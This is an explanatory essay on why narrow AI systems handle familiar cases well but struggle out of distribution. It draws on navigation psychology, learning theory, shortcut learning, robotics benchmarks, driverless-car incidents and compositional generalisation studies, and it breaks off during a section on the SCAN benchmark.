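# Why narrow AI systems follow known routes well but struggle to construct new ones

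## What is the difference between knowing routes and having a map?

In machine learning, engineers write a general-purpose program, and a computer adjusts it until it performs well on a large collection of examples. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is built this way, including image classifiers and the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. LLMs learn to predict the next piece of a text.

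Critics have long complained that narrow AI systems are brittle. A program may handle thousands of cases well and then fail on one that looks only slightly different to a person. One popular explanation compares a trained model to a driver who has memorised many trips through a city and can sometimes join two of them, but who has no map and doesn't know which districts those trips never entered. The driver does fine until a journey requires a road that none of those trips used.

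We need to define "route" and "map" for software before we can judge whether the comparison is fair. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how the same two words apply to rats and people.

### What a trained model is

A neural network computes a function, which Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write as y = f(x; θ) in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on deep learning. The input x might be a photograph, the output y might be the word "cat", and θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses pairs of inputs and correct outputs to adjust θ little by little until the function's outputs are close to the correct ones on average. The result is a learned mapping, a function from inputs to outputs with parameters fitted to examples. In ordinary use, the parameters then stay fixed.

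Statisticians describe the source of a system's training examples as a probability distribution, called the training distribution, which assigns a frequency to each kind of situation. A new situation is in distribution if it comes from the same source and out of distribution if it doesn't. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the mismatch between training and deployment as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_deploy(X, Y), and points out that calling a situation "out of distribution" doesn't specify what has changed. For a robot, it might be the starting position, the sensors, the effect of its movements or what it earns reward for.

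The classical theorems about learning guarantee good results on new cases only when those cases come from the training distribution. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates this limit with a training set of cat and dog photographs that all happen to have a red pixel in the top left corner. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that does the same but swaps the two answers whenever that pixel is yellow. Both rules fit every training example, but they disagree about every photograph where the pixel is yellow. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody seriously expects a practical classifier to fail in this way, so something beyond the classical theorems must explain why it doesn't. They suggest a preference for rules that depend on few features. "Out of distribution" therefore covers both a harmless change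 to one pixel and a change that leaves the system with no basis for an answer.

A narrow system is trained or built for one limited kind of task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give as a prime example the chess computer Deep Blue, which outplayed people at chess and could do nothing else. They treat generality as the ability to reach many goals in many environments, so narrowness is a matter of degree along many dimensions. An LLM is far less narrow than Deep Blue. Humans have similar limits, since most human plans fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

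### Routes and maps in the psychology of navigation

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, made the phrase "cognitive map" famous in 1948. Many of his contemporaries thought a rat in a maze learns a chain of responses, each triggered by what it senses at that point. Tolman thought the rat also learns where places lie relative to one another. He distinguished a strip map, which holds one path to the goal, from a comprehensive map, which would still be useful if an experimenter blocked the path or moved the start.

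Tolman's best-known evidence came from the sunburst maze, which he and two colleagues described in 1946. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and offered 18 new ones fanning out from a table. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. The experiment is still in textbooks, but its result has rarely been reproduced. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, including the original, and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, the subjects favoured paths next to the familiar one, which is roughly what habit without a map would produce. What Tolman meant is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the 1948 article in the light of later psychology badly distorts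 it.

The distinction survived, and later psychologists found better tests for it. *Using a picture (or a thousand words) for supporting spatial knowledge* describes Siegel and White's framework, which long dominated the field and divides spatial knowledge into three kinds. Landmark knowledge is knowing that the town has a library. Route knowledge is knowing the sequence of actions that leads from the library to the school. Survey knowledge is knowing how the places are laid out, including the directions and distances between them.

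Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, place graph knowledge between route and survey knowledge. A graph is a network of places joined by passable paths. Someone with only route knowledge has a list of instructions such as "at the fountain, turn left", which doesn't help when the road is blocked. Someone with a graph can work out a detour, because the graph records which places connect to which. A straight shortcut across unfamiliar ground takes survey knowledge, since no remembered path leads that way. Detour tests and shortcut tests therefore measure different kinds of knowledge.

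Chrastil and Warren gave volunteers ten minutes to walk around a virtual hedge maze and find eight objects. They then put each volunteer beside one object and asked for the shortest way to another, with a barrier across the usual path on 40% of the trials. The volunteers reached the right place on 53.3% of the open trials and 59.8% of the blocked ones, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Among the successes, 62.6% of the open paths and 90.1% of the detours were new to the volunteer. The 62.6% is better evidence that volunteers knew more than routes, because a barrier pushes people off familiar paths in any case. If they had known only the routes they had walked, none of their paths would have been new.

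The same researchers had earlier asked people to walk straight towards an unseen object in this maze. The average error was around 70 degrees, compared with 90 for blind guessing. Most people seem to have learned a usable network of routes but had a poor sense of the overall layout. The viewpoint from which people learn a place also matters. In *Does an Oblique/Slanted Perspective during Virtual Navigation Engage Both Egocentric and Allocentric*, those who learned a virtual city from street level were worse at finding shortcuts than those who saw it from above or at a slant.

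It would be unfair to expect more than a graph from software, so from here on "map" means a representation of states and the connections between them, from which many routes can be worked out. A state may be a street corner, a chess position or a half-finished proof. A route is one sequence of steps, or a single direct association, that leads from a given input to a good output.

A map is also much more compact than a list of routes. A town laid out as a grid of ten blocks by ten has 220 stretches of street between neighbouring corners. There are 184,756 shortest routes from one corner of the town to the opposite one (the number of ways to arrange ten steps east and ten steps north), and other pairs of endpoints would add more routes to the list.

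### A toy town and four abilities

Suppose a traveller has learned two trips across a small town, one from A through B to C and the other from D through B to E.

Going from A to C is recall. The traveller repeats a known route, and a stored list of turns is enough.

The traveller can get from A to E by recombining the two trips, following the first as far as B and the second from there. A traveller who has stored only "second left, then right" and "straight on, then right" must first recognise that the trips cross at the same corner. This is obvious to a reader only because both trips are described using the letter B. Even after the traveller recognises the corner, the stored turn may be wrong, because a right turn for someone arriving from D can be a left turn for someone arriving from A.

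Some people also learn routes without being able to combine them. *The Acquisition of Survey Knowledge by Individuals With Down Syndrome* describes two studies in which participants learned two short routes and then had to find the shortest way across both. In the first study, two of seven participants with Down syndrome succeeded, compared with five of nine typically developing children of the same mental age, though these groups were tiny. In the second, 10% of participants with Down syndrome and 59% of the comparison children succeeded. In both studies, a large minority of the comparison children also failed to join the routes.

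Now suppose the street from B to C closes. Finding another way to C is rerouting, and the two trips alone are not enough for it because every known way to C uses that street. A traveller with a map of the known streets can at least find this out by checking them all. If the traveller has also walked a street from E to C on another errand, they can use the map to find the route A-B-E-C. Rerouting requires more than recombination because the traveller has to drop a route that used to work and compare what is left.

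Finally, the traveller wants to reach F, but no combination of known streets leads there. The traveller must find an untried street, which requires a different kind of record, one showing that E has three exits, of which one leads to B, one leads to C, and the third is untested. Going to E and taking the third exit is exploration. A traveller without such a record might still find F by wandering at random, but the time this takes grows quickly with the size of the town.

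### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that AI systems know routes and lack maps circulates in many forms, and the following numbered version is a composite.

1. A trained model is a learned mapping. Training sets its parameters, and ordinary use leaves them alone.
2. Training rewards good outputs on the training examples. A large enough stock of routes can supply those outputs, so training does not require a map.
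3. The model therefore ends up with a stock of routes, some of which it can chain together, and with no map from which to build others.
4. Training also leaves the model with no record of the situations that the examples missed.
5. Some situations out of distribution call for a route that is neither in the stock nor a short chain of routes from it.
6. In those situations the model fails, and because it has no record of its gaps, it gives no warning.

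The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is weak because training might produce a map even if it doesn't require one. The ten-by-ten town suggests why. Once the examples cover enough routes, storing the 220 streets takes less space than storing the routes themselves. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes a similar claim about language from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Sutskever holds that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately, over many different texts, is learning a model of the world that produced them. Mitchell contrasts this with other researchers' view that LLMs succeed mostly by "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of training data. Only experiments can settle the question, including tests on taxi routes like those discussed in Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*.

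People who repeat the argument also tend to drop the word "some" from premise 5. They conclude that a model must fail on every input outside its training distribution, but the yellow pixel is a counterexample.

Premises 3 and 4 make two claims. The map claim is that the model has no map from which to build routes. The gap claim is that the model has no map of its own gaps. Either could be true while the other is false.

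A navigation program might hold every known street in the toy town and be able to plan any journey over them. The map claim is false of this program. But if its data does not distinguish "there is no street here" from "nobody has looked here", it will report that F is unreachable, presented no differently from its other answers, so the gap claim is true of it. Another program might store the two trips as fixed lists of turns, along with a log of every journey it has made. Asked for the way from A to E, it can correctly report that it has never made that journey, but it cannot work out the route, even though both halves are in its memory. The map claim is therefore true of this second program, and the gap claim is false.

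A chatbot's admission that it does not know something is therefore not evidence that it can plan, and a system that finds a new route may still be unable to identify the limits of its competence. Deliberate exploration requires both abilities, because the traveller has to know which exit is untested and how to reach it.

### Who holds something like it

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles described below, states the map claim in terms of programs. In *Deep Learning with Python* he describes an LLM as a database of millions of small text-processing programs, learned as a by-product of predicting text. A prompt retrieves one of these programs and runs it. Chollet recalls that for some months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the familiar trick question has one kilo of each. He argues that such models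 can't recombine stored pieces on the fly into a new program for the problem at hand. He grants that they can handle "known unknowns", which are variations that developers foresaw and covered in the training data, such as a new camera angle. But he writes that an LLM is "helpless" when shown something with no direct equivalent in its training data. That claim is hard to reconcile with results from 2026 on environments nobody had explained to the systems.

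Chollet denies recombination outright, but John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks LLMs can recombine what they know over short distances but lack global consistency. In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”* he imagines cutting a world map into snapshots and dropping them in a bag. In his picture, an LLM can pull out three or four snapshots and chain them to answer a question, but it never assembles the whole map. His example is a mathematical proof in which each part makes sense locally, but the LLM defines a symbol one way and some lines later relies on an incompatible meaning.

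Wentworth says he is arguing with his "skeptic hat" on, and he accepts that larger models assemble larger consistent pieces. Several commenters replied that people do the same thing. One pointed out that students and professional mathematicians also let a term change its meaning halfway through a proof. Another suggested shuffling together the sentences of two proofs that share variable names and asking a model to sort them back into two, which would make Wentworth's impression of LLMs measurable.

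The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that LLMs lack a world model. The term usually means an internal representation of how an environment is structured and how it changes, which a system uses to predict or act. In his June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus says the representation must also be persistent, stable and updatable. An ant has a world model in this sense because it keeps a running estimate of its position as it wanders, and can walk straight home. Marcus's main example is chess. The LLMs of that time played well in standard openings, which are common in the training data, but began to make illegal moves by the middle of the game. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over a knight, and then make that move in a game.

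An illegal move is good evidence that whatever information the model has about the board is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it has none. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a system with an unfamiliar profile of strengths will sometimes fail at things that look obvious, and that such errors alone do not show a lack of general ability. Marcus himself accepts one solid example of a network with a board model, for the game Othello. He also complains that nobody can point to where an LLM stores its facts about a given person, but this demand is stricter than the definition of a map above, and people might not meet it. Scott Alexander, in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, a reply to an earlier round of the same criticism, argued that people too have only messy habits of thought, which approximate a world model when they work well.

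Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, starts from an old account of problem solving as finding a path of moves from a starting state to a goal. Somebody first has to draw the map by deciding what the states are, which moves are allowed and what counts as arriving. Roitblat argues that in AI people do this, and he calls the dependence on them "anthropogenic debt". He lists seventeen human contributions to a generative model, from the training data and the number of layers to the prompt, and only one contribution by the machine, which is adjusting parameters.

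Roitblat illustrates the missing ability with a search for a diamond in a dark room. The searcher can feel along the floor or stop and look for the light switch. Current models can do either if a designer has built it in, he writes, but they cannot switch from one to the other by themselves, and they cannot solve a problem that needs an insight nobody has yet published. This was a prediction about the models of early 2025 and their foreseeable successors, and a single clear counterexample would refute it. Where a system's structure came from is a separate question, since a traveller can find a new route with a map someone else made.

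### What exactly is on trial

These critics are mostly talking about a bare network, which turns an input into an output with nothing else attached. Many working systems include more than the network. Some add search, which generates and compares candidate sequences of steps at the time of use instead of answering directly. Others run inside a harness, the software around a model that controls its memory, its tools and the input it receives at each step.

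These additions can change the conclusion. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to Chollet, LLMs without search grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while their score on the original puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. OpenAI's o3, which used a lot of computation to solve each puzzle, scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. Chollet accepted this as the first sign of "genuine fluid intelligence" in an AI model, though he thought the cost showed how inefficient the method was. The division of labour is easier to see in older hybrids such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. People wrote the procedure that searched through possible moves, and learned networks evaluated the positions and moves.

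Suppose a network in the toy town has learned only to name the streets leaving whatever corner it is shown. It cannot find a route from A to E by itself, but a search program that calls it repeatedly and combines its answers finds A-B-E. If the harness also keeps a record of every exit tried so far, the same system can walk to E, take the untested exit and discover whether it leads to F. The network's parameters are identical in all three cases, and the gap claim remains true of the network even when adding the record makes it false of the whole system.

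## Why does a trained network do well near its examples and badly far from them?

Premise 2 of the argument holds that training rewards good outputs on the training examples. Mathematically, training searches for parameters θ that make the average error on those examples small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss ℓ measures how far the output for xᵢ is from the correct answer yᵢ, for instance by squaring the difference. The usual way of adjusting θ is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter L and moves each parameter in the direction that lowers L. The formula contains only the n examples, so a wrong output on any other input does not increase L.

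### What a test score guarantees

Networks still do well on many inputs that were not in their training data. Part of the explanation is random sampling, which also makes opinion polls work. Engineers usually set some examples aside before training and test the finished network on them. If these are n random draws from the same source, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the long-run rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 test examples, the chance of being off by more than 1.4 percentage points is below 5%.

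A network's error rate on its training examples is a less reliable estimate of its error rate on new examples than a test on separate examples would be, because gradient descent picked the function for doing well on the training examples. If it picked from M possible functions, the upper bound on the probability that the two error rates differ by more than ε rises from 2e^(−2nε²) to 2Me^(−2nε²), where n is the number of training examples. The engineers therefore need more examples for the same assurance.

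Both limits apply only to the source that supplied the examples. Suppose one in 10,000 cases from that source is of an unusual kind that the network always gets wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in the test score. If engineers then use the network where one case in ten is of this kind, it will fail on at least a tenth of its cases, even though the test result is still correct for the original source.

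In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measure performance far from the training examples by extrapolation error, the average loss on inputs from outside the region that those examples can come from. A good test score doesn't limit this error, because many functions agree on the examples and differ elsewhere.

Examples alone do not determine a function's values elsewhere. For instance, the curve y = x² passes through the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), but so does y = x² + c·x(x − 1)(x + 1) for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the added term is 24c, so y can take any value, depending on c. More examples would add factors to the product, but c could still be any number.

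Something other than the examples must therefore determine which of the functions that fit them the network learns. Researchers call this the inductive bias. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, include the architecture (how the network's units connect), the choice of training data and the loss function among its components. Xu and colleagues add that gradient descent favours some functions over others, even when the network is large enough to represent nearly any function.

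### How a ReLU network continues a curve

For one common type of network, mathematicians can describe the choice exactly. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A simple network of such units with one input x computes

f(x) = c + Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ)

Each unit puts one bend in the graph, at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ, and the graph is straight between bends and beyond the outermost one. This alone doesn't determine the graph's shape close to the data, because the outermost bend might be far away.

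Xu and colleagues proved that the graph straightens quickly for idealised networks with two layers and infinitely many units, trained on squared error by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. As the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance travelled. The researchers also trained ordinary finite networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their outputs beyond the training range. The fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and the straightening began almost at the edge of the data.

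A network trained on y = x² with examples between −1 and 1 can approximate the curve inside that range with short straight pieces. Twenty equal pieces joining points on the curve are never off by more than 0.0025. The curve has slope 2 at the right-hand edge, and if the network continues with that slope, its output beyond the edge is 2x − 1. It then predicts 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

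The error in this example is x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)², the square of the distance from the edge of the data. At x = 1.1 the error is 0.01, so the network does well just outside its data, but it gets steadily worse farther out. Collecting more examples between −1 and 1 would make the pieces in that range shorter and more accurate, but would not reduce the error of 81 at x = 10.

Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. The networks succeeded on linear functions when the training examples lay in every direction from the origin. When the examples had only positive values in some dimensions, the networks often failed even on linear functions. Extrapolation also depends on the kind of unit. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated quadratics well, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring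 produces higher powers.

Engineers can make a network extrapolate by building the nonlinear steps of a task into its architecture, so that it only has to learn the linear ones. For example, to find the length of the shortest route to a place, one can add each neighbouring place's distance from the start to the length of the connecting street, then keep the smallest total. The addition is linear, but choosing the smallest is not. A ReLU network that has to learn both may choose correctly only for street lengths like those in its training data. If "take the smallest" is built in, the network only has to learn to add, which it can do correctly even outside its training range. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points. With suitable structure, inputs and training data, these networks predicted shortest paths well on graphs whose size, shape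 and street lengths were all outside the training range.

A network therefore does badly far from its data only when its built-in way of extrapolating differs from how the real relationship continues. In the shortest-path case, people made the two match, which they could do because they already knew the form of the solution. Roitblat would count this as another example of anthropogenic debt. The theorem is also hard to apply directly to LLMs, because their input is a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary, and it is unclear what it would mean to go ten times as far in the same direction.

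### Shortcuts

A network can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, so it had been using position.

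Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It works on the training examples and on new samples from the same source, but not when the source changes. No test on samples from the same source, however large, can distinguish a shortcut from the rule people intended. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned this shortcut. The rule a network learns from these pictures therefore depends on its architecture.

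Shortcuts also occur in practical systems. Image classifiers that recognise cows in fields have missed cows on beaches, because grass was a good clue in their training pictures. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Aaronson, Lee and Li say that a preference for rules with few features protects classifiers from the yellow pixel. The same preference could lead a network to rely on the metal token, because the token takes very few features to detect.

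Animals do this too. Geirhos and colleagues tell an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

The learner generalised in all of these cases. The star-and-moon network would have classified any number of new pictures by position. Geirhos and colleagues describe the problem as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", and they note that networks also label abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty. The comparison with memorised trips misses this kind of error. A driver who steers by the colour of the shopfronts may have a general method, but it will fail in a town where the shopfronts are painted differently.

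### Is every new input an extrapolation?

With a single input variable, we can easily tell whether a new case lies between the training examples or beyond them. Predicting a case between them is called interpolation, and predicting one beyond them is called extrapolation. According to a popular slogan, networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. For inputs with many dimensions, such as images with thousands of pixels, the usual definition uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new input is inside the hull and as extrapolation if it is outside.

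Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the slogan is wrong under this definition, because in high dimensions almost every new input lies outside the hull. An input inside the hull must at least fall within the range of the training examples on every feature. With 1,000 examples, a new input from the same source has a 999/1,001 chance of falling within the range on any one feature. With 1,000 independent features, its chance of falling within the range on all of them is (999/1,001)^1,000, or about 13.5%. The hull fills only part of the region defined by these ranges, so the chance of falling inside it is lower still.

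Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull of the examples unless their number exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even for new samples from the same source.

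A network doesn't compare raw pixels, so the hull should arguably be measured on the features it computes. Balestriero and colleagues tried this with a network that was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and turns each image into 512 numbers. Using 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, they found that 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30.

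Image classifiers get most test images right, even though nearly all of those images lie outside the convex hull of the training examples, so being outside the hull can't be what makes a network fail. The slogan that networks interpolate but can't extrapolate therefore needs a different definition of extrapolation, and Balestriero and colleagues ask for one that matches how well networks perform.

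Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it was applied to the wrong space. If training examples sit at the two ends of an arc and new ones fall along it, the new points are between the old ones along the arc, but none is on the straight line joining the ends, which is the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot suspected that a network's features lie on a curved surface of this sort. He trained networks on handwritten digits and on small photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 outputs of the last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstruct the outputs from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep nearly all of the classification accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

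This only partly rescues the slogan, because compression can make outside points look like inside ones. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and used eight standard methods to draw them in two dimensions. In the drawings, many corners appeared surrounded by others. Whether an input counts as interpolation therefore depends on which space we measure it in.

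Bonnasse-Gahot's second result depends less on that choice. He compressed the features to 16 numbers, so that about half of the test images fell outside the hull, and found that distance to the nearest training example predicted mistakes much better than whether an image was inside the hull. Images close to an example were usually classified correctly even outside the hull, and images far from every example were more likely to be misclassified even inside it. Distance also predicted mistakes when he used the original 128 numbers.

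The curve y = x² also illustrates this. Suppose the examples cover −1 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and the network bridges the gap between them with a straight line. At x = 0, which is inside the hull, it predicts 0.25, but the true value is 0. If the network continues past x = 1 in a straight line with slope 2, its prediction at x = 1.01, which is outside the hull, is off by 0.0001.

A trained network becomes more likely to make errors as an input gets further from the nearest training example, measured in the features the network has learned. The evidence comes from small classifiers on two easy collections of images, and one combination of classifier and collection did not fit the pattern under some measures of distance. Part of the correlation may also come from difficulty, since an untidy handwritten digit is both unusual and hard to read. Distance in learned features can also differ from similarity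 as a person sees it. For a network that relies on background, a cow on a beach may be closer to empty beaches than to other cows.

### Robots with familiar objects and unfamiliar errands

*AC-VLA* (Peng, Peng et al., 2026) tested π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. On simulated tabletop tasks from a set called LIBERO, the controller succeeded 97.4% of the time when the tasks were like those in its training data. It then attempted two groups of 20 tasks that combined familiar sub-tasks in new ways, with 150 attempts at each task. Its success rate fell to 35.5% in the group that tested spatial relations and 46.6% in the group that tested new goals.

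The parts of these tasks were familiar, so a person would have judged the tasks very close to the training data. But in the training demonstrations, each object always went to the same place. When the researchers told the controller to put the cream cheese on the stove, it picked up the cream cheese correctly. While placing it, though, the controller still gave heavy weight to the part of the image showing the bowl, where the cream cheese had gone in training.

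Peng and colleagues attribute the network's poor performance far from its examples to two causes: it copies whole trajectories instead of learning "grasp" and "place" as separate skills, and it relies on close-up textures from a camera on the robot's wrist. To separate the skills, they used an LLM to split each instruction into sub-tasks and a program to cut the recorded movements wherever the gripper opened or closed or the arm nearly stopped. To reduce reliance on the wrist camera, they hid its view during the placing phase of training, so that the network had to find the destination with the overview camera.

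| Training data and method | Familiar tasks | New spatial tasks | New goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole demonstrations | 97.4% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| Sub-tasks only | 61.4% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Whole demonstrations and sub-tasks | 96.6% | 51.6% | 67.5% |
| Whole demonstrations, wrist view hidden | 96.5% | 47.3% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of data, wrist view hidden | 96.7% | 64.2% | 73.3% |

Hiding the wrist view is the clearest test of the shortcut explanation because it adds no examples, yet it raises success on new goals by 20 points. Training on sub-tasks alone helped with new tasks but hurt performance on long familiar ones, because the controller no longer learned how to combine the sub-tasks. With both remedies, the controller still failed more than a third of its attempts at the new spatial tasks.

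On a physical arm, the two remedies together raised success on new tasks from 35.0% to 82.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 93.7% to 88.7%, though there were only two new tasks and four familiar ones. Peng and colleagues also mention a method that blends two familiar tasks while the robot is acting, with reported success rates of 85% and 81% on the simulated new tasks. That method needs hand-tuned settings, but its results suggest that π0.5 already had most of the movements and had trouble joining them. Peng and colleagues expect the gap to shrink if the training data cover most pairs of objects and destinations, in which case the new tasks would no longer be new.

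A robot's own mistakes can also take it into situations that its training data don't cover. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) notes that most demonstrations show only successes, so the data contain little about what to do after a slip. If a controller has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, it gets through 100 steps without a slip only 37% of the time. After the first slip, it may be in a position that no demonstrator reached, where another error is more likely. Zheng and colleagues let a trained controller fail, recorded what it did, and used a second action generator to steer it away from similar movements.

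### Averages and rare situations

Waymo's driverless taxis have a very good average safety record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that they have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The same study found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). Waymo's own figure is 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

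On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated entries into work zones and a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt of the year. The problem had persisted despite a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles and later software changes, both mentioned in Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

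The two records are compatible because a crash rate per mile mostly reflects common situations. A car could handle every closed lane badly and still have a low crash rate. The news reports don't explain why the cars entered the closure. Waymo may well have trained on construction zones, and its driving system is more than a single network. The incident is good evidence that an average can hide a specific weakness, but much weaker evidence that missing training data caused it.

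### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Averages can also hide unreliability in the strongest current LLMs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or visual details but keep the same logic. The researchers gave each of 18 models every question six times.

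The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Some drop is inevitable because small error rates compound. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right for only 61% of families. The real figure is higher because a model's mistakes cluster on particular questions, some of which it gets wrong every time.

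Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly even after the researchers had removed questions that more than one of the four volunteers got wrong.

When one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually missed only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Models from different companies often fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused little trouble. Questions that are nearly the same to a person can evidently be quite different for a model, so the mistakes don't fit a simple picture in which a whole region of questions lies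 too far from the training data.

Few of the mistakes look like recall of a memorised route. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes resemble the one in Chollet's example about ten kilos of steel. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73%. These shares are approximate because an LLM assigned the labels, though a second LLM produced similar shares.

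The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers also matters, mainly for text and symbols. Reducing this reasoning from high to low in Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cut its score for getting all 16 answers right from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. The model's parameters were the same at both settings, so much of its reliability on the symbolic tasks came from the reasoning it did after receiving the question.

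## Can a model join steps it knows in an order it has never seen?

Many new problems consist of familiar parts. For example, a traveller might get from A to E by joining halves of two known trips. Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve such problems by combining their parts.

Problems made of known steps can be unfamiliar in different ways. Sometimes only the combination is new. Someone who knows "jump" and "walk twice", for example, can work out "jump twice". Sometimes the chain of steps is longer than any in training, as when a pupil who has practised on three-digit numbers multiplies five-digit ones. And sometimes the solver knows every step, but nobody has shown them how to break up the problem. A surveyor who can measure angles and distances on the ground still has to think of using them to find the height of a mountain.

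### Learning to jump twice

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn conjectured that neural networks cannot generalise to new combinations of steps they know. Thirty years of attempts to show the opposite produced inconclusive evidence, according to *Jump to better conclusions* (2018). In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced a cleaner test called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "jump left twice" and must output the matching actions, "turn left, jump, turn left, jump". A small grammar generates 20,910 commands from only 13 words.

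The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. A network that had seen only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right, so these networks could recombine what they had learned.

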